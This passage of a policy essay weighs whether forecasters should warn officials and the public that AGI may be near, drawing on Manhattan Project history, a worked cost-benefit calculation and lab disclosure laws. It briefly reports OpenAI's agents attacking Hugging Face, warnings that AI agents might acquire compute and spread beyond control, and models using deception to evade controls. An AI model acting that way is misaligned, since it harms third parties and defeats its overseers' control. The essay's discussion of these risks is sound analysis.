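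Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that states which expect rapid progress also believe that small leads are decisive. If so, hearing "AGI by 2028" could make officials more willing to cut corners even if the forecaster never mentioned a rival. This link is a plausible assumption about what officials believe, not a result of the model. A forecaster worried about it can say that a lead of a few months may be worth very little if nobody can control the resulting system.

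Enmity between teams also affects the risk of disaster. When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, and μ is 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero. The numbers aren't realistic, but they support Karnofsky's view that it matters a great deal whether people hear about AGI as a contest or as a shared danger.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 an American body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended almost exactly what Karnofsky feared. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue.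 They defined AGI both as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so it isn't clear what the programme would have had to build. The recommendation contains no warning that AGI could be dangerous to its makers.

All twelve members, from both parties, voted to approve the report, and they put the AGI programme among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. Their recommendation of the programme is the best evidence that talk of AGI can push officials towards racing.

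Rivalry with China explains much of what the commissioners wanted. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, so its members were likely to see any important technology as a contest with China. One of them, Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The report is almost 800 pages long but gives no real evidence for this. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation.

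But rivalry alone can't explain why the commissioners asked for AGI instead of better chips or more drones. Somebody had to persuade them that AGI was close enough to pay for. AI companies had been saying so for some time, and Aschenbrenner had argued in an essay five months earlier that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the American government would have to take charge of building it to stay ahead of China. The commissioners credited no one in their recommendation, so it is impossible to tell whether he influenced them. If he did, they were following a call to race rather than the kind of warning that Karnofsky kept to himself. Defenders of telling people can fairly say that when careful people stay quiet, officials hear about AGI from those who want to win the race to build it, though critics can fairly answer that a careful warning might have had the same effect on the commissioners.

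The recommendation also achieved little by itself. Thirteen months later, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, which is much less than a crash programme to build it.

### Washington and Beijing in 2025

The Trump administration tried to speed up American AI in 2025. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The next day he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. In July the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which promised faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI.

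Warnings about AGI are a poor explanation for most of this. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it hindered innovation. Stargate was mainly a private investment by companies that wanted more computing power. Kokotajlo's AI 2027, the warning that Vance read, came out in April 2025, after the administration had chosen its direction.

DeepSeek's R1 model probably had more influence than forecasts of when AGI would arrive, because it showed officials that a Chinese company could compete, which a forecast could not do. R1, released on 20 January 2025, came close to the best American models and was apparently far cheaper to train. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

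Warnings may also have contributed to the race by provoking a backlash. In Paris in February 2025, Vance told world leaders that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He had evidently heard the case for caution and found it politically useful to oppose it. But he might well have favoured light regulation anyway, since much of his party and the technology industry did.

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission's purpose was to use AI for scientific research at the national laboratories, not to build AGI as in the commission's similar-sounding proposal. The commission may have made the Manhattan Project comparison more popular, but American politicians also usually make it when they want a large scientific programme.

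Foreign governments are the hardest audience to judge, because their beliefs are partly secret. Kokotajlo says security experts at major labs told him they assumed Chinese agents had already got in and could take anything they really wanted. If they are right, Chinese officials learn little from a blog post about timelines. They may learn much more from how the American government responds to the same forecast, because a rival state that starts to build an AGI programme is much harder to ignore than a blogger. A warning could therefore reach China indirectly.

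China's public actions up to the end of 2025 don't suggest that warnings about AGI had sped up its efforts to build it. In 2017 its government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, long before most people with short timelines were talking to officials. The plan's targets were for an AI industry of ordinary size and did not require AGI. In July 2025, three days after Trump's AI plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In August the government published a programme to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Neither looks like a rush to build AGI, although a state could make such announcements while running a secret project, and offering to cooperate commits it to little.

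Chinese companies were more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that his goal was AGI. In September 2024, his engineers saw that OpenAI could greatly improve a model by training it to reason at length before it answered. DeepSeek's R1, which used a similar approach, appeared four months later. A demonstration and a commercial success drove this competition. American restrictions on chip exports, which began in October 2022, also gave Chinese leaders a strong reason to want their own supply. The officials behind those restrictions believed that AI would soon matter enormously. Short timelines therefore probably did affect Chinese policy, but through American officials acting on their beliefs rather than through a public warning.

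### What the atomic bomb shows

Both sides of the debate cite the atomic bomb, and each is right about part of the history. Those who favour holding back point out that scientists warned a government about a dangerous technology and helped start an arms race. Those who favour telling people point out that the project's secrecy hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The closest historical parallel to a private briefing on AGI is the letter Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It explained that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible, that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt learned about the possible weapon and the rival that might build it from the same letter.

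Roosevelt's first response to the letter was modest. He set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. The large programme came two years later, after a British committee had calculated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one might be ready during the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that estimates in 1939 and 1940 had ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1944 the United States was spending 0.4% of its national income on the project. The warning got officials to pay attention, but a credible technical estimate persuaded them to spend. An AGI forecast usually resembles the letter more than the calculation, but it becomes more like the calculation as the forecaster supplies more evidence.

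The scientists' fear of a German bomb was also mistaken. In June 1942, just as the American effort was growing, the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme because it would take too long to affect the war. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the remark as part of a letter to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in 1945.

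A government can therefore race hard against an opponent who isn't racing. This happened again in the late 1950s, when American analysts warned of a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a few years. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had about 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The harm here came from a false claim about a rival. A forecaster can say that AGI may be near without making such a claim, but listeners may add it themselves, as Helberg did.

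Kokotajlo's parallel concerns the secrecy that followed. The AI Futures Project essay says that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid the project from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. In 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, to stop asking about the project's factories. A few congressional leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, but most members voted for the project's budget without knowing what it was for. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's design to Soviet agents.

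This is strong evidence that a secret project can hide from its own legislature more easily than from a determined foreign power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project essay argued that some of the spies wanted to prevent a single country from dictating to everyone else, a problem that telling Congress would not have solved. But the episode is about a lab or a government hiding a working programme. It doesn't show that a private person who keeps a forecast to herself does comparable harm, or that publishing the forecast would be harmless.

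In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet agents had already obtained British reports, so his letter was only one reason for the programme that followed.

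People with short timelines can reveal their views in the same way if they have spoken about them often and then suddenly stop. If a researcher has never published a predicted date for AGI, nobody will notice a change when they stay silent. Labs that used to publish their methods and no longer do are a closer parallel, and rivals noticed that change years ago.

Secrecy about technical results may have worked. In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons fission releases, a number that determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway on 22 April. Two days later, two German chemists wrote to the army about the possibility of nuclear explosives. In 1940 Szilard and his colleagues did withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers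 measured graphite the following year, got a discouraging result, probably because their samples were impure, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite mainly because of its cost.

Readers could learn how to proceed from the graphite measurement and the neutron count. The modern equivalents would be a training method or the result of an important experiment. A forecaster has good reason to leave such details out of her explanation, but they give her little reason to hide the date she predicts for AGI.

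### Calls to slow down in 2026

By September 2026, far more people had heard that AGI might be near. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia head Jensen Huang were openly talking about AGI's arrival after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI's definition of AGI covers only economically valuable work.

Some of the loudest calls for restraint came from inside the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes. He thought no lab had solved how to control and monitor AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he believed it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that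 AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, warned that AI agents might earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond anyone's control.

In the story Karnofsky used to explain his reticence, his friend hears only that AI will be powerful, whereas these people had clearly understood the danger too. They are not a representative audience, since they had spent years thinking about AI and had seen the systems themselves. Events had also given them new reasons to worry. OpenAI paused some of its development after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the incident persuaded it to pause when years of warnings had not. Employees can also call for restraint while their employers resist it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said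 technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's opposition to mandatory outside audits in several states.

The American government's response was closer to what Karnofsky expected. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Later that month, according to CBS News, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

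These statements are good evidence that officials can understand that AI is powerful, hear experts say it is dangerous, and still treat it as a contest, but weaker evidence that the warnings made anyone go faster. Bessent was refusing to slow down, and since January 2025 he had served in an administration committed to winning the race. The warnings did not change that policy, but there is no sign that the administration would have been more cautious if Pachocki and Hubinger had said nothing. By this time, the premise that telling people adds little to the race seems sound for the labs and the American government, though it was much less certain in 2022.

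The United States and China also took a small step towards cooperation that month. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing described the talks more plainly, as a dialogue on AI. By holding such talks, officials all but admit to each other that they take advanced AI seriously, an admission that advocates of reticence once hoped to delay. Rivalry and the summer's incidents may have done more than forecasts to bring the two sides together, and neither government had promised to slow down. But Bessent's case against a pause depends on the claim that China would not join one, and American officials could now ask China about that at a regular meeting.

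## What to tell, to whom, and how the gains compare with the costs

People who expect AGI soon can say so in several ways, some of which do more for preparedness or add less to the race than others. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers helps to compare them.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that AGI is 60 months away, and that governments start preparing only 12 months before it arrives unless someone warns them. A warning brings AGI forward by a months and has probability p of making governments start now. If they do, they have 60 − a months to prepare instead of 12, which is a gain of 48 − a. If they ignore the warning, they gain nothing. The expected gain in months of preparation is therefore

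p × (48 − a)

The disadvantage is that safety researchers have months less time to learn how to control AGI before it exists.

If p is 0.25 and the speed-up, a, is 6 months, governments gain 10.5 months on average and researchers lose 6. If p is 0.1 and a is 18 months, governments gain 3 months on average and researchers lose 18. The gain equals the loss at a speed-up of 9.6 months when p is 0.25, and at about 4.4 months when p is 0.1.

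A warning would have to be very influential to bring AGI forward by 18 months. If spending on AI development doubles every year, as assumed earlier, bringing AGI forward by 6 months takes a permanent increase in spending of about 41%, and 18 months takes nearly a tripling.

A month of research on systems close to AGI may do more good than a month in which a ministry drafts a plan. In the first example, a warning is better unless a month of research is worth more than 1.75 months of preparation. In the second, silence is better unless a month of preparation is worth more than six months of research. Preparation probably has diminishing returns, since a government's first year of hiring and drafting should help more than its fourth.

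### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts the full speed-up even when governments ignore the warning. That makes sense if excited investors cause the speed-up. If it comes from governments that believe the warning, it happens only with probability p, so the expected loss is p × a. Then p cancels out, and the warning is worthwhile whenever a is below 24 months. The second example becomes a gain of 3 months against a loss of 1.8. But a government that responds by racing may not prepare at all, which makes this result less reassuring.

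The result also depends on when governments would have started anyway. Incidents can alert them, as they did in the summer of 2026. If governments would have begun 36 months before AGI without any warning, the expected gain falls to p × (24 − a), and the first example gives 4.5 months against 6. Another forecast is therefore probably worth less in late 2026 than it would have been in 2022, though it probably adds less to the race too.

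Some of the other omissions favour speaking and some favour silence. AGI might be twenty years away, in which case the warning would waste effort and damage the speaker's credibility. Competitors might respond by taking fewer precautions without going any faster. But a warning might also lead to a treaty or a licensing law that slows everyone down, which would make *a* negative.

Legitimacy can count as a further benefit, so that the public's chance to take part adds some number of months to the gain. In the second example, that chance would have to be worth more than 15 months to justify the warning. Alternatively, legitimacy can be a constraint, so that no result of the calculation can justify silence. The calculation is then useful only for choosing among ways of telling people that respect their right to know. The constraint most plausibly applies to ministers and to labs that have already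 built a powerful system, while an outside forecaster can reasonably treat legitimacy as a benefit to weigh.

### Briefings, forecasts and proposals

In the first example, raising p by ten percentage points adds 4.2 months to the net gain, while cutting a by one month adds only 1.25 months. With numbers like these, a speaker should accept a slightly higher risk of acceleration in return for being much more convincing.

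A confidential briefing keeps *a* low among investors, because they don't hear it. It can raise *p*, since the speaker can answer doubts and choose listeners who have the power to act. But an official who isn't allowed to repeat what she heard can't ask independent experts whether it is true, and the officials most likely to get such a briefing include those who worry most about rival countries. Voters learn nothing from it, so it does little for legitimacy.

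A public forecast reaches voters, but its effect on p depends heavily on whether listeners trust the forecaster. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, gave a year-by-year account of how he expected AI to develop. Dean Ball thinks AI will take a long time to spread and that some of the risks are overblown. But he said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that the essay had described life in 2024 so well that he could not easily discount Kokotajlo's forecasts of catastrophe. Kokotajlo volunteered that his biggest mistake was expecting far more AI-driven propaganda and censorship than anyone had carried out. He had also drafted a part about 2027 in which AGI arrives, but found it too confusing to publish and later regretted that he "didn't have the guts to finish it".

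One sceptic's change of mind is weak evidence about legislators, most of whom will never reread a three-year-old forecast. But it suggests that a forecaster can raise *p* by publishing detailed predictions early and admitting which ones failed. If she attaches probabilities and leaves out technical methods, she adds little to *a* among the labs, though she may still excite investors.

Another obstacle is that officials who believe a warning often have no policy to adopt, so it helps to pair the warning with a specific proposal. Amodei released his June 2026 essay with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for job losses, and said Anthropic intended to back them with substantial funding. If a proposal binds every competitor, no lab would fall behind by obeying it. But opponents can attack the proposal and dismiss the warning with it, especially if the speaker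 sells the technology. An independent expert with the same proposal might be more persuasive, but would have less money to promote it.

### Proposals to publish what labs have built

Labs could also tell people how near AGI is by publishing measurements of what their systems can do. In TIME in October 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo made four proposals and said that each could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

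- A lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the lab.
- A lab would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from unintended.
- A lab would publish its safety cases, which explain why its models will pursue the intended goals or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
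- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, modelled on the final version of SB 1047.

The first measure does the most to show how near AGI is, and it would probably help rivals little, because they would learn that a capability exists but not how to get it. With so few frontier labs, they could often guess whose it was. The greater weakness is that each lab defines "major" in its own safety plan, so a lab with vague definitions would have little to announce. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast, liked the proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith. He also wanted compulsory testing by outsiders.

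Kokotajlo went further the next year in the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI. He wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not train AGI in secret. Companies would also commit in advance that, once a model reached a set score on certain benchmarks, they would post their best internal results on every capability of interest. They would then give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models they were still using internally. They would also keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it on social media without asking permission.

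These proposals would probably raise both p and a. A legislator who doubted a lab's claims could ask any of thousands of researchers who had used the model. But the 2025 plan would show every rival exactly how far behind it was, while the 2024 plan lets a lab stay anonymous. A government that wanted the benefit without most of the drawbacks could start with outside access and delay the public scoreboard.

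Labs can share different information with different audiences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Brass et al.) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. These reports would help policymakers write better-targeted rules and help other developers manage their risks.

### What the law makes labs report

California's SB 53 requires some disclosure. The law, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they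 must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

A lab doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own use. It must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed the assessments from public disclosure to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

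The public therefore learns least about the systems that would give the earliest sign of AGI. SB 53 partly meets Thompson's condition for legitimate secrecy, that citizens should know what kinds of secret exist. Citizens know that labs file confidential summaries, and a lab that redacts a published document must generally describe what it removed and why. But the law does not require anyone to tell them if a lab has built AGI and is using it in private.

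Labs must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, so if a model escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody, the developer would generally have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of incidents with names removed.

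New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that the act gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so officials could respond to new evidence without waiting for another bill. As in California, legislators removed compulsory audits from the final version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that they dropped whistleblower protections too.

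The European Union's detailed duties are in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted the safety chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a signatory is complying, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty to report incidents covers a model's whole life, not only its deployment, according to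 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The European code also comes closest to requiring a forecast. Under it, signatories estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and they can give a range or a probability distribution. The tiers concern particular dangers such as biological weapons, so the estimates are not AGI timelines, but a regulator who compared several could learn a good deal about what the labs expect.

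Reports of this kind keep *a* close to zero because investors and rivals never see most of them. They should raise *p* among the officials who read them, because those officials can compare what several labs say. But the officials who read California's reports on internal use work in a state emergency office and can't make national policy.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

AI companies may first notice that AGI is close when AI starts doing much of their research, which outsiders would struggle to see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had said in January that such evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

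On 17 September Anthropic released a prototype of a regular measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and concluded that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the research and development, but did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

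The index is a valuable early sign of progress towards AGI but a poor guide to when it will arrive. It covers one kind of work at one company, whereas AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work. It also measures how Anthropic uses Claude, so it could rise because staff had learned to delegate, or fall because managers had restricted the agents after an incident. Extending the trend isn't sensible either, because going from under 1% to 26% takes almost five doublings, and two more would take the index past 100%.

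A share of work also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working hours, work led by Claude took no human time, and everything else went no faster, Anthropic would finish its research about 1.35 times as quickly. In an internal survey, its staff had estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of about 4. Both figures could be right if Claude also greatly speeds up the work it doesn't lead, but the index can't show whether it does. The survey may also be unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The review adds that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully, so the absence of any AL5 work is not very reassuring.

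Above all, Anthropic is measuring itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A high figure may impress investors and a low one may calm regulators, so it is hard to say in which direction a company would be tempted to bias the result. Changes over time are more informative than the level if Anthropic keeps the method fixed. If it replaces the AI rater with a newer model, even the trend becomes doubtful.

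Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to data and systems comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the same work. If their figure were close to 26%, legislators would have much better reason to believe the index. If other labs then used the same method, no single company's marketing could explain a rise across the industry. Publishing the index might intensify competition between labs somewhat by showing rivals how much research they could hand to their own models, but most of them are already trying to do that.

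### Total research transparency

Outside evaluators currently work under tight limits, as a METR employee describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at four labs, it had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk. It could not simply ask a lab to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the labs' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

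The AI Futures Project would remove nearly all of these limits. In July 2026 it published AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence until about 2040 through a verified deal between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". The plan calls this total research transparency. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a lab's researchers can see, including code and experimental results, and could pay to run any experiment those researchers can run.

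The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside guarded data centres. To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out, the centres would send out only about one megabyte a second and copy everything they sent to a public database. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take more than eleven days. Members of the public could bid for a share of the connection to request other information.

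The project also considered milder versions. In one, researchers and auditors from both countries would work inside a secure site and release redacted reports. In a stricter one, the staff could not leave or send anything out except finished models for public use. The project roughly guesses that 67% of new algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% with redacted reports and 14% under the strictest security. Its members say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates. They still prefer total transparency because they fear badly designed regulation more than they fear secret projects using leaked methods. Under total transparency, any scientist could point out a flaw in a safety case, so officials would not have to rely only on biased advice from the company they regulate.

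They also expect openness to weaken the race, because a company has little reason to build a less controllable kind of AI for a competitive advantage if its rivals can copy the method the same day. They concede that a company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it, since it couldn't hide the results. They expect leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the plan. The METR employee admires the plan but says it would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and erase much of America's lead over China, and expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

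In the terms of the worked comparison, p would be very high, since any government could watch AGI approaching. While the deal held, limits on the pace of research would keep the value of a low or negative, even though everyone had the latest methods. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume between nearly level competitors, each strongly tempted to cut corners for a small lead. Without a deal, a single lab that published everything would mostly be helping its rivals.
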